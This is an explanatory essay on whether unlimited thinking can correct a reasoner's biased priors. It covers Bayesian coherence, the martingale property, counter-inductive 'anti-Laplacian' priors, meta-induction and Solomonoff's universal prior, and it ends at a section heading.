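# Can unlimited thinking time correct a reasoner's biased priors?

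## What thinking can change and what only evidence can

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing some piece of evidence. A doctor may overestimate the chance of a rare disease, or a juror may start out too sure of guilt, and neither may have a way to notice the error. Whether unlimited thinking time would lead such a reasoner to the truth depends on what is wrong with the prior and on whether "thinking" includes looking at the world. Here, "thinking" means computation on what the reasoner already has, and "evidence" means new observations.

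### Why more time sounds like a cure

Some calculations reach the right answer despite a mistake along the way. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce opened an 1898 lecture with an example, which Faunce (2023) reproduces in *(Beginning of) The First Rule of Logic, by C. S. Peirce*. Peirce's method for finding the cube root of 2 starts with any three numbers. Each new number is three times the sum of the last two, plus the number before those two. After enough rows, dividing a number by the next one and adding 1 gives a close approximation. Starting from 1, 0, 1, the column continues 4, 15, 58, 223, and the tenth number gives 1.2599213, against a true value of 1.2599210. Peirce then deliberately wrote 16 instead of 15, and the tenth number gave 1.2599208, which is about as close.

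Peirce thought reasoning in general works this way, and that it tends to correct its conclusions and "even corrects its premises". If he is right, a bad prior should do no more lasting harm than a bad starting number.

But the column recovers from a slip only because the rule for continuing it is correct. If the rule quadrupled the sum instead of tripling it, the column would settle just as steadily on about 1.206 and stay there however many rows followed. A prior often behaves like a starting number whose influence fades when plenty of evidence comes in, but it behaves like the rule when none does.

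Peirce's case for self-correction relied on evidence. Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, shows that Peirce meant a method of testing theories by experiment, and that he distrusted prior probabilities, which he thought expressed little more than our preconceptions. His example of a corrected premise was a star catalogue, where reasoning from many observations gives positions more accurate than any single observation. The thesis has been criticized even in this experimental form. Mayo defends it but quotes another commentator's view that no part of Peirce's philosophy of science has drawn more severe criticism.

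### Beliefs as probabilities

Philosophers usually make the question exact with Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8. If she held that credence before checking the barometer, it is her prior with respect to the barometer reading.

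Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a prior. Strike out every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. On learning that a fair die has landed on an even number, a reasoner moves its probability for a six from 1/6 to 1/3. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

A reasoner who changes probabilities in this way, and in no other, is conditionalizing.

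A coherent reasoner's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.75 to rain and 0.30 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. She would pay 75 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if it rains, and 30 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if it doesn't. If she bought both, she would lose 5 dollars whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

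A reasoner is calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a miscalibrated reasoner whose "30%" events happen 80% of the time. A reasoner can be coherent without being calibrated. A desert forecaster who says 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain every morning is coherent, because her probabilities sum to 1, but badly miscalibrated. She can check her coherence by thinking, but to check her calibration she has to compare her forecasts with the weather.

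### Who is doing the thinking

Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this follows from the laws of probability, which require that if one claim implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Any true statement of arithmetic follows from 1+1=2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of pi as it is that 1+1=2. More thinking time can't change this ideal reasoner's beliefs, because it has no consequences left to work out. Without evidence, any bias in its prior remains no matter how long it thinks.

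People and physical computers are limited reasoners. A limited reasoner can be unsure about a digit of pi and settle the matter by calculating, but no amount of calculating will reveal how an unseen coin landed. Thinking can also change a reasoner's view of the physical world. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He made no new observation, yet he rightly became more confident in the theory. Bayesians disagree about how to describe this. The usual reply is that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the old data, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being unsure of a logical fact is hard to reconcile with coherence. Einstein's calculation showed that evidence he already had supported the theory. Thinking alone can correct a prior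 in this way only when the reasoner already has evidence against it and hasn't yet worked out what that evidence implies.

*Against strong bayesianism* argues that the ideal reasoner should not be seen as a limited one with infinite time, because an "idealised version" of a process can turn out to be a different type of thing. The ideal reasoner it discusses starts with a list of every way the universe could be, written as every possible computer program. A limited reasoner does not acquire such a list by thinking for longer.

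In the most generous version of the question, the reasoner has unlimited evidence as well as unlimited time. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, two coherent reasoners who share an endless stream of evidence must each be certain that their opinions will merge. The result depends on those conditions, and critics add that being certain of merging doesn't guarantee it, and that merging may take too long to be useful. Even when opinions do merge, the evidence brings them together, and the extra time only allows more of it to arrive.

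### Four kinds of error

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A reasoner can go wrong about it in at least four ways.

- **Incoherence.** The reasoner gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.5.
- **Badly proportioned weights.** The reasoner allows for every possible bias, but puts far too much probability on a coin that nearly always lands heads.
- **Leaving out the truth.** The reasoner is certain that the coin is fair. Its prior is misspecified, meaning that it gives no weight to the process that in fact produces the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by something, and zero times anything is zero, so after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses this reasoner still gives the next toss 0.5.
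- **Distorted reading of evidence.** The reasoner expects heads and records some of the tails as heads. It may apply Bayes' rule faultlessly to the false record, in which case more tosses can entrench the error.

Thinking can correct incoherence better than it can correct other errors, but even then only partly. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim A and 0.5 to its negation. It can detect the error by adding the two and seeing that they come to 1.2 instead of 1. It could then lower the probability of the negation to 0.3, or lower that of A to 0.5. Both repairs are coherent, but the reasoner still leans towards A after the first and has no view after the second.

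One family of arguments for coherence offers a way to choose a repair by appealing to accuracy. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. Measured by squared error, 0.6 and 0.4 is such a set, with a total error of 0.32 against the original 0.34 if A is true, and 0.72 against 0.74 if A is false. Neither of the two repairs above has that guarantee. But the guarantee is only of a slight improvement on the starting point, and it treats both original numbers as equally suspect. If the reasoner had good grounds for the 0.7 and picked the 0.5 carelessly, 0.7 and 0.3 is the better repair, but the reasoner can recognize this only by considering its grounds for each number.

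When reasoners are coherent, more thinking won't uncover an error in their arithmetic. Suppose Ada and Ben consider the same coin before anyone has tossed it. Ada's prior is equivalent to having seen one head and one tail, so she gives heads a probability of 0.5. Ben's is equivalent to having seen nine heads and one tail, so he gives heads 0.9. However long they spend deriving consequences from their priors, neither will find a contradiction, and their estimates will stay at 0.5 and 0.9. Tossing the coin brings their estimates closer together. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Ada is at 0.598 and Ben at 0.627, and after 600 in 1,000, they are at 0.600 and 0.603.

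Some philosophers would object that Ben should have known better from the start. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, but objective Bayesians also demand freedom from bias, usually through a principle of indifference, which requires spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to. If they are right, a reasoner can find fault with a coherent prior just by thinking. But "evenly" is ambiguous. Suppose a square has sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. The probability that they are shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, but 1/5 if we spread it evenly over areas. A more sophisticated version of the principle, based on physical symmetries, gives 1/2. Defenders have replies to the puzzle but have not agreed on a method, and Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, still counts the choice of priors among the main problems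 for Bayesianism. His proposed solution draws on reliabilism, a rival tradition in epistemology that focuses on the reliability of the processes that produce beliefs.

### Why a coherent reasoner cannot foresee its own correction

Perhaps Ben could imagine the tosses instead of making them. He could run through every possible sequence, work out what he would believe after each, and adjust now. A short proof shows that this gets him nowhere. Let *e* range over all the results he might see. His expected future probability for a hypothesis H is the average of his later probabilities, weighted by how likely he thinks each result:

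$$\sum_e P(H \mid e)\,P(e) = \sum_e P(H \text{ and } e) = P(H)$$

The first step follows from the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the results must occur. So the expected future probability equals the present one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, after their term for a fair game.

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a process is equally likely to have a success rate of exactly half or an unknown rate, with all rates equally probable. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the "unknown rate" hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.84. The analyst now expects a sixth success with probability 0.80, which would raise the hypothesis to 0.90. A failure, with probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results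 average to exactly the current probability, 0.84, and the same would be true if the analyst looked ahead 100 billion observations.

The property is somewhat useful for testing other people's reasoning. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* applies it to witch trials, in which fleeing counted as proof of a woman's guilt and staying counted as proof that the devil had detained her. If both possible results would raise a probability, it should have been higher already. But the property applies only to a reasoner who expects to conditionalize on what they see. Someone who knows she will have forgotten tonight's dinner by next year can rationally predict that she will be less confident then about what she ate.

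Real evidence still helps, on average. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* describes Alice, who gives probability 0.1 to a die being loaded so that it shows a five one time in five. If it is loaded, four times out of five she will see something other than a five and drop to 0.096, further from the truth. But a five would raise her to 0.118, so her average after one roll is 0.1006, slightly closer to the truth. If the die is fair, her average falls to 0.0999, which is also slightly closer. Alice cannot predict which way her average will move because she does not know which die she has. Imagining rolls cannot replace rolling the actual die, because she would have to imagine them using the prior that is in question.

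### Rules for changing the rules

The reasoner in the opening question lacks a correction rule, which would tell it how to change its own priors or methods when they perform badly. For example, it could lower its 80% forecasts to 60% if fewer than 60 of the last 100 events it called 80% likely have happened. Such a rule needs a test and an instruction for what to do when the reasoner fails it. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025) supplies a test by modelling checks on a Bayesian's evolving probabilities as bets. Roughly, if a gambler keeps getting richer by betting at the reasoner's own odds, something is wrong with the odds. Both the forecasting rule and the betting test need outcomes, so a reasoner that only thinks could not use them.

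A correction rule may not be separate from a prior. Some Bayesians build self-correction into the prior by requiring that the true hypothesis would eventually gain high probability, and keep it, if evidence accumulated forever. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, argues more generally for starting with norms on later beliefs and working backwards to the priors that would satisfy them. On that approach, much of what looks like a rule for repairing priors becomes a standard for choosing them.

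There is also a formal reason for doubt, because what looks like a change of prior can sometimes be redescribed as ordinary conditionalizing in a larger space of possibilities. According to *Superconditioning* (2024), doing this for several sets of possible later probabilities at once requires the prior to be a weighted average of each set. For example, a reasoner at 0.5 might follow a rule that sends it to 0.3 or 0.8. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 bring the average back to 0.5, so the "correction" could pass for learning. If the rule might instead send it to 0.6 or 0.8, the correction could not pass for learning, since no weighting of those numbers gives 0.5. The reasoner would know today that it was going to become more confident, and by its own standards it should have moved already.

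## A reasoner who expects the future to reverse the past

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, describes possible minds which believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. He calls their priors "anti-Laplacian" because they reverse Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for predicting from past cases. When asked why they keep using priors that never work, these minds reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They treat past failure as evidence that the priors will work next time.

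Philosophers had introduced this reasoner, the counter-inductivist, half a century earlier to raise a problem in a debate over whether induction can justify itself. Induction is the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, and a counter-inductivist expects the opposite.

### Two rules for one urn

Suppose someone draws balls from an urn, putting each one back before drawing the next, and has so far seen R red balls and W white ones. Laplace's rule of succession gives this probability that the next ball is red:

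$$\frac{R+1}{R+W+2}$$

An anti-Laplacian reasoner uses the count of white balls instead:

$$\frac{W+1}{R+W+2}$$

After 90 red balls and 10 white ones, Laplace's rule gives 91/102, or 0.89, and the reversed rule gives 11/102, or 0.11.

Laplace's rule results from a prior that treats every proportion of red balls as equally likely, conditionalized on the draws, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. Ada used this rule when she gave heads a probability of 0.598 after 60 heads in 100 tosses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports that Laplace himself applied it to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. From the same sunrises, the reversed rule gives those odds that the sun won't rise.

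Laplace's rule has critics too. After one case, it gives odds of 2 to 1 that the next will be the same. The logician John Venn found the rule hard to take seriously, and gave the example of someone who sees one shark with a pilot fish beside it and concludes that the next shark will probably have one too. A defender of the reversed rule can fairly ask why Laplace's prior is any better.

The laws of probability don't rule out the reversed rule, because it is coherent. At every step its probabilities for red and white add up to 1, and multiplying them along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. For two draws, it gives 1/6 to red-red, 1/3 to red-white, 1/3 to white-red and 1/6 to white-white, which add up to 1. The same holds for sequences of any length.

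The reversed rule is exactly right for an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball, if each drawn ball is put back along with a new one of the opposite colour. After R reds and W whites, that urn holds W+1 red balls and R+1 white ones. Expecting a reversal can also make sense in less contrived cases. In Yudkowsky's example, an urn began with 10 red and 10 white balls, and someone has removed 3 red and 6 white. Seven of the remaining 11 are red, so the chance of drawing red is 7/11, where Laplace's rule would give 4/11. The anti-Laplacian mind goes wrong by treating the whole world as an urn of this sort.

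The reversed rule violates exchangeability, the assumption that the order of observations doesn't affect their probability. It gives red-red-white a probability of 1/8 and red-white-red 1/6, whereas Laplace's rule gives both 1/12. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exchangeability is a natural way to formalize the idea that the past resembles the future. But a reasoner can reject exchangeability without becoming incoherent.

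### A record of failure as a recommendation

Max Black argued in 1958 that induction can support itself. Inductive arguments with true premises have mostly led to true conclusions so far, so the next one probably will too. Wesley Salmon had already identified a problem with such arguments. According to Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Salmon pointed out in 1957 that counter-induction can support itself in the same way. Counter-inductive predictions have mostly failed, so by counter-induction the next one should succeed.

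Suppose the anti-Laplacian reasoner bets on every draw, and red takes the lead at once and keeps it. The reasoner therefore bets on white every time, and after 100 draws it has lost 90 bets and won 10. Applying its rule to this record, it estimates its chance of winning the next bet as (90+1)/(100+2), or 0.89. A Laplacian who bet on red every time has won 90 and lost 10, and also gets 0.89, so by their own standards the two have equally good reason for confidence.

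Brian Skyrms's textbook *Choice and Chance* sorts such arguments into levels. On level 1, a reasoner predicts ordinary events, such as the colour of the next ball. On level 2, it predicts whether its level-1 predictions will succeed, on level 3 whether its level-2 predictions will, and so on. It can justify each level by appealing to the one above, but there is always another level to justify, and a counter-inductivist can do this for as many levels as any other reasoner.

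In the betting example, the levels agree. The reasoner gives white a probability of 0.89 at level 1, and gives the bet on white the same probability of winning at level 2. With unlimited thinking time, the reasoner could check as many levels as it liked and would find nothing to correct.

### Examining a mind with that same mind

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can escape this problem by stepping outside their own mind. A person has to use their brain to judge whether to trust it, and even a decision to trust a computer instead is made with the brain. He advises using everything one's mind can currently do to question everything, including one's principles of reasoning. A reasoner who finds a principle flawed should change it, then look again using the improved principles.

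He denies that this is ordinary circular logic. He imagines a sheet of paper with two statements on it: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If people could learn about helium by believing the sheet, they could discover the nature of the universe without observing it.

Philosophers would call the sheet premise-circular, because its conclusion is already among its premises. In 1953 Richard Braithwaite distinguished this from rule-circularity, in which an argument uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. Black's argument and Yudkowsky's reflection on his own brain are both rule-circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends such arguments because even the most basic rules of logic have no other kind of support. It proposes presuming that a way of reasoning is reliable until it is shown not to be. This standard permits induction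 but rules out counter-induction, which has a long record of false conclusions.

A counter-inductivist would accept the record and draw the opposite conclusion from it. David Papineau, another defender of rule-circular arguments, grants that they can't persuade a counter-inductivist. He says the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It lets people who already reason inductively check that their beliefs about their own reasoning fit together.

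Yudkowsky's self-examination is more than circular in one respect, because induction could fail it. If a Laplacian had lost 90 bets and won 10, Laplace's rule would put the chance of winning the next at 0.11, and the Laplacian would have reason to give up the rule. Nothing could count against the sheet of paper by its own standard. Counter-induction can also fail its own test, but it does so when it has been working. An anti-Laplacian who had won 90 bets out of 100 would put the chance of winning the next at 0.11, and would trust the rule only after losing most bets.

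This difference is a good reason for us to prefer induction, but it doesn't correct the anti-Laplacian mind, which could work out the comparison and still expect to do better on the next draw. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this. He asks whether most random minds would be wrong even after becoming self-consistent, and replies only that our minds aren't random, because natural selection shaped them.

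In his account, people lose their religious faith by using the ordinary abilities of a human brain to examine it, not by emptying their minds and starting again. They notice that prayers go unanswered, or that a story makes no sense even on its own premises. People can correct themselves this way because they have more than one way of judging. His account suggests that the anti-Laplacian mind can't do the same, because it has only the reversed rule and no other way to judge that rule.

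### One chance in a million that Laplace is right

Even a very faint doubt is enough to change this. Suppose the reasoner gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that Laplace's rule describes the urn, and the rest to the reversed rule. Then the first *n* balls are all red. Laplace's rule gave that run a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

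and the reversed rule gave it

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{1}{(n+1)!}$$

where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. Dividing the first by the second gives *n*!, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of Laplace's rule by that amount. Nine reds multiply them by 362,880, which is too little to overcome odds of a million to one. Ten reds multiply them by 3,628,800, which is enough.

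| Reds in a row | Odds multiplied by | Probability of Laplace's rule | Probability that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.00012 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 39,916,800 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

After eight reds the reasoner is still 87% confident of white. Three reds later it is 90% confident of red.

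The run doesn't have to be all red. If 90% of the balls are red, the two rules' probabilities of red eventually settle near 0.9 and 0.1. Each red ball then multiplies the odds against the reversed rule by about 9, and each white ball divides them by about 9, so ten typical draws multiply them by about 9 to the power of 8, or 43 million. If half the balls are red, both probabilities settle near 0.5. The reasoner may then keep favouring the reversed rule for a long time, but it loses little because the two rules make similar predictions.

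The reasoner corrects itself only by conditionalizing, which works because its prior gave a small weight to Laplace's rule. It can't switch to that rule just by thinking. Before the first draw, it expects its probability for Laplace's rule to stay at one in a million on average, because of the martingale property.

*The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2019) shows how much such a small prior weight can hurt a Bayesian's forecasts. Suppose we score forecasters by logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A Bayesian who mixes several rules never has a total loss that exceeds any one rule's by more than minus the natural logarithm of that rule's prior weight. For a weight of one in a million, the extra loss is at most 13.8, however long the run and whatever the sequence of balls. A forecaster who gives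 50-50 odds twenty times loses about the same amount.

The starting weight can still be so small that no evidence the reasoner will see can overcome it. If Laplace's rule started with a weight of 10<sup>-158</sup>, a hundred reds in a row would just fail to make it the favourite. Schurz notes that for every finite amount of evidence, some prior is too biased for that evidence to correct. If the weight is exactly zero, the prior excludes the truth and no amount of evidence can correct it.

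### Weighting methods by their record

A reasoner could also compare its forecasts with those of other methods. Hans Reichenbach argued in the 1930s that induction will succeed if any method can. One objection is that a clairvoyant might succeed where induction fails. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers this with meta-induction, which applies induction on Skyrms's second level, to the records of forecasting methods. A meta-inductivist averages the forecasts of all the available methods and gives more weight to those that have done better so far. If a clairvoyant outperformed science, the meta-inductivist would soon be following the clairvoyant.

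The version with the best-known guarantee gives each method a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\eta L}$$

where *L* is the method's total loss so far and *η* controls how heavily a bad record counts. For *N* methods and *T* rounds, IISc's *Lecture 3 Scribe Notes* (2014) set *η* to the square root of 8 ln *N*/*T*. Regret is the amount by which the meta-inductivist's loss exceeds that of whichever method turns out to have been best. With this setting,

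$$\text{regret per round} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.034 per round, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning and Games* (2006) shows that no forecaster can improve on this guarantee in the long run if loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, even one that an adversary picks to cause trouble. It does have other conditions:

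- The number of methods is finite.
- Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the loss function is convex, meaning that an averaged forecast never loses more than the average of the separate losses.
- The forecaster may give an average, such as 0.7, and doesn't have to answer yes or no.
- The forecaster knows the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise, Schurz's bound is 1.77 times the square root of ln *N*/*T*, or 0.085 in the same example.

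Sterkenburg shows why averaging matters. Suppose one method always predicts red and another always predicts white. If the meta-inductivist has to name a colour, an adversary can make all its predictions wrong, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time.

Suppose the pool contains only Laplace's rule and the reversed rule, and 1,000 balls are drawn from an urn that is 90% red. Laplace's rule has an average squared error of about 0.09 per draw, and the reversed rule about 0.73. The meta-inductivist's average error is guaranteed to be at most 0.019 higher than that of Laplace's rule. But if every method in the pool is bad, a forecaster can match the best of them and still be badly wrong.

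The bound is a theorem, so an anti-Laplacian mind could prove it just by thinking. Whether it would then become a meta-inductivist depends on its attitude to risk. It believes the reversed rule already gives the best forecasts, so it expects mixing in another rule to worsen its score on average. The theorem limits that loss to at most 0.019 per draw. This is a small loss for a reasoner that wants protection in case it is wrong, but a reasoner that cares only about its expected score would not accept it. Even one that did would need to see some draws before the weights began to change.

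Schurz also uses meta-induction to defend induction itself. He argues that inductive methods have been the most successful so far, which gives a meta-inductivist a reason to favour them without assuming induction from the start. Sterkenburg concludes that this "comes remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction, with two qualifications. First, induction must be so far ahead that the weighted average practically matches its forecast, because many worse methods could together outweigh the best one. Second, the argument supports sticking with induction only for now, since its record could get worse. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg adds that the guarantee must cover a pool of methods that grows as people propose new ones.

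In his 2024 paper, Schurz says that the results do extend to growing pools. He accepts the qualification "for now" and sees nothing wrong with it, because the evidence for any scientific theory is also only the evidence to date. He is more worried by a later form of Sterkenburg's objection, which is that meta-induction supports predictions only about the next event. In response, he extends the method to the distant future and uses it to justify exchangeability, the assumption that the reversed rule violates. He concedes that this doesn't cover laws that are supposed to hold forever.

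Critics still doubt the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* accepts the theorem but finds obstacles in that step. Another objection is that two methods can agree without sharing a justification. A coin flip sometimes gives the same answer as careful reasoning, but this doesn't make flipping coins a sound method. These critics don't dispute the theorem, which is all that an anti-Laplacian who wants protection against being wrong would need.

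### Could there be such a mind?

Yudkowsky thinks natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with anti-Laplacian priors. An animal that felt safer near a predator after every attack would leave few descendants. This explains why we don't meet such minds, but they are still possible, since anyone who can program Laplace's rule can program the reversed one by swapping its two outputs. Selection also corrects the population without correcting the reasoner, because the animal dies with its prior unchanged. And evolution hasn't removed every misplaced expectation of reversal from humans. Some roulette players, for example, think black is "due" after a run of red.

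Yudkowsky also describes these minds as "anti-Occamian", meaning that they think simpler theories are less likely to be true, but no prior can favour complexity without limit. Suppose there are infinitely many theories, but only finitely many of any given length. If some theory has a probability of 0.0001, at most 10,000 theories can be at least that probable, because the total can't exceed 1. Every theory longer than all of those must then have a probability below 0.0001.

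The argument is sound, but it doesn't affect the reversed rule for drawing balls, which gives a definite probability to every sequence. It also still allows a strong bias towards complex theories. A reasoner could list the million shortest theories and give a probability of 1/2 to the longest of them, 1/4 to the next longest, and so on down to the shortest, with the tiny remainder shared among all the theories not on the list. It would then prefer the more complex of any two theories it was ever likely to consider. The simplest theory's starting probability would be that of the longest on the list, halved about a million times. Making the two equally probable would take about a million observations, each twice as likely if the simplest theory is true as if the longest on the list is.

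## A Bayesian predictor whose prior leaves out the truth

The anti-Laplacian reasoner could recover if it gave Laplace's rule a one-in-a-million chance of being true, but not if it gave the rule no chance at all. The obvious precaution is to give a nonzero probability to everything that could be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter urging the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

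A reasoner can easily break the rule by accident. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the example of someone who studies ravens using Laplace's prior, which spreads probability evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens and so gives none to any single proportion, including 100%. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, this person gives a probability of 0.50 to the next thousand all being black, 0.001 to the next million, and zero to an endless series of black ravens. Someone who had reserved half of the prior for "all ravens are black" would give that hypothesis a probability of 0.999 after the same 1,000 ravens.

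In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a universal prior, which extends this remedy by giving some probability to every pattern that a computer program could generate.

### A weight for every program

Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin flips. The chance of getting one particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, defines the probability of a string of data *x* as the chance that such a random program prints something beginning with *x*:

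$$M(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the programs *p* that print such an output, excluding any that only add unused bits to a shorter program. The length of *p* in bits is |*p*|. To predict the next symbol, the predictor compares the probabilities of *x* followed by 0 and *x* followed by 1.

Hutter shows that this is nearly the same as conditionalizing with a prior over every computable process, meaning every process whose probabilities a program could calculate. The prior gives each process a weight of 2<sup>-K</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple processes get most of the weight, but every process gets some. The prior also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet, so the predictor never has to add one.

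If one of these processes produces the data, the predictor's total error is limited. Let *M<sub>t</sub>* be its probability that symbol number *t* is a 1, and *μ<sub>t</sub>* the true probability. Then, approximately,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor's total expected squared error is at most about 347. Because this limit covers an endless sequence, the errors must shrink towards zero. On average, the predictor is off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times. This holds even for a pattern as obscure as every 74th binary digit of pi, an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

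A bias in the weights therefore raises the limit by only a finite amount. Each halving of the true process's weight adds at most 0.35 to the limit, so a predictor that gave the process a weight of 2<sup>-2000</sup> instead of 2<sup>-1000</sup> would have a limit of 693. The universal prior also has such a bias, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Hutter accepts that this can make forecasts from short sequences arbitrary. Solomonoff treats the choice of language as the way to include prior knowledge, since a language with useful concepts built in gives the true process a shorter description.

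Nobody can run this predictor, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints, including programs that run forever without printing anything more. In effect, the predictor has already had unlimited thinking time, and a real reasoner can only approximate it.

Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that even a very close approximation can fail badly. Suppose an approximation falls short of the exact predictor by only 0.01 bits in total, averaged over the sequences that the exact predictor expects. In a world that starts with an opening to which the exact predictor gives a probability of one in a million, the approximation could answer 50-50 for the next 10,000 symbols, because such a rare case hardly affects the average. In the worst cases, the extra error grows exponentially with *K*.

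The extra error stays small when averaged over worlds in proportion to their prior weights. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but can do badly in rare situations. The small average is reassuring only if the prior is roughly right about which worlds are rare, and a biased prior may not be.

### A box that no program could imitate

The error limit assumes a computable world. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens selling black boxes that solve it, answering one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the aliens' claim.

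A reasoner with the universal prior couldn't come to believe the aliens, though people might, because every hypothesis it considers is computable and the true one isn't. However many answers the box gives, some programs will fit all of them, if only by listing them, and the reasoner will divide all its probability among those programs. Wei Dai (2010), in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, argued that such a reasoner could be highly intelligent and yet never realize that its prior is wrong. He contrasted it with human philosophers, who came up with the universal prior and later found reasons to doubt it.

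One reply was to ask what "realizing" could mean here. A Bayesian's prior fixes in advance how it will respond to every possible series of observations, so the Bayesian has no separate standpoint from which to judge the prior. This describes a Bayesian accurately, but it supports Wei Dai's conclusion. The claim that the prior is wrong has a clear meaning, namely that it is misspecified, and a reasoner that can't entertain that claim can't discover that it is true.

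Yudkowsky had made a better reply in an earlier discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Wei Dai, 2009). He suggested thinking of the universal prior as a list of every computable way of predicting the world, rather than every computable world. Someone who believes in the box still has to forecast by some method, and that method is on the list if a computer could imitate the person's brain.

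Hutter proves a version of this for any world, computable or not. The predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable forecaster by at most *K* ln 2, where *K* is now the length of the forecaster's program. So the predictor could learn testable facts about the box, such as that the programs it labels as stopping do stop if run for long enough. This limit is finite but can be enormous. If describing a person's way of forecasting took a billion bits, the predictor's loss could exceed that person's by as much as someone would lose by giving 50-50 odds a billion times.

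Wei Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the predictor at forecasting, but argued that a human could beat it at making decisions. In his example, a player can take a sure payoff of 2<sup>-100</sup> in each round or gamble on getting 1 if the round is special and nothing if it isn't. The gaps between special rounds grow so quickly that no program can work out when those rounds will come. Someone who knows this can prove that always taking the sure payoff is better than always gambling, even though they can't calculate the chance of a special round.

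The universal predictor keeps giving a probability above 2<sup>-100</sup> to special rounds at easily described places, such as twice as far along as the last one. It gambles on those rounds and loses, and its losses grow without limit over an endless game. The human has the advantage of knowing how the game works, though, and each loss is minuscule. Yudkowsky asked whether such failures would arise outside specially constructed cases. Even so, the example shows that a limit on forecasting error doesn't guarantee good decisions.

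Wei Dai is right that the predictor can't come to believe that the box is uncomputable, however much computation or evidence it has. His critics are also right that this may make its forecasts only slightly worse.

A richer prior might include the box, but Wei Dai doubts that any prior could include everything. For any precisely definable prior over the whole numbers, we can choose a very small probability that is easy to write down, then describe a number as the smallest one to which the prior gives less than that probability. This description is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given the number more. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words". It also applies to any prior proposed as a replacement, but it shows only that the prior gives the number too little weight, which is less serious than giving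 it none.

### What the convergence theorems require

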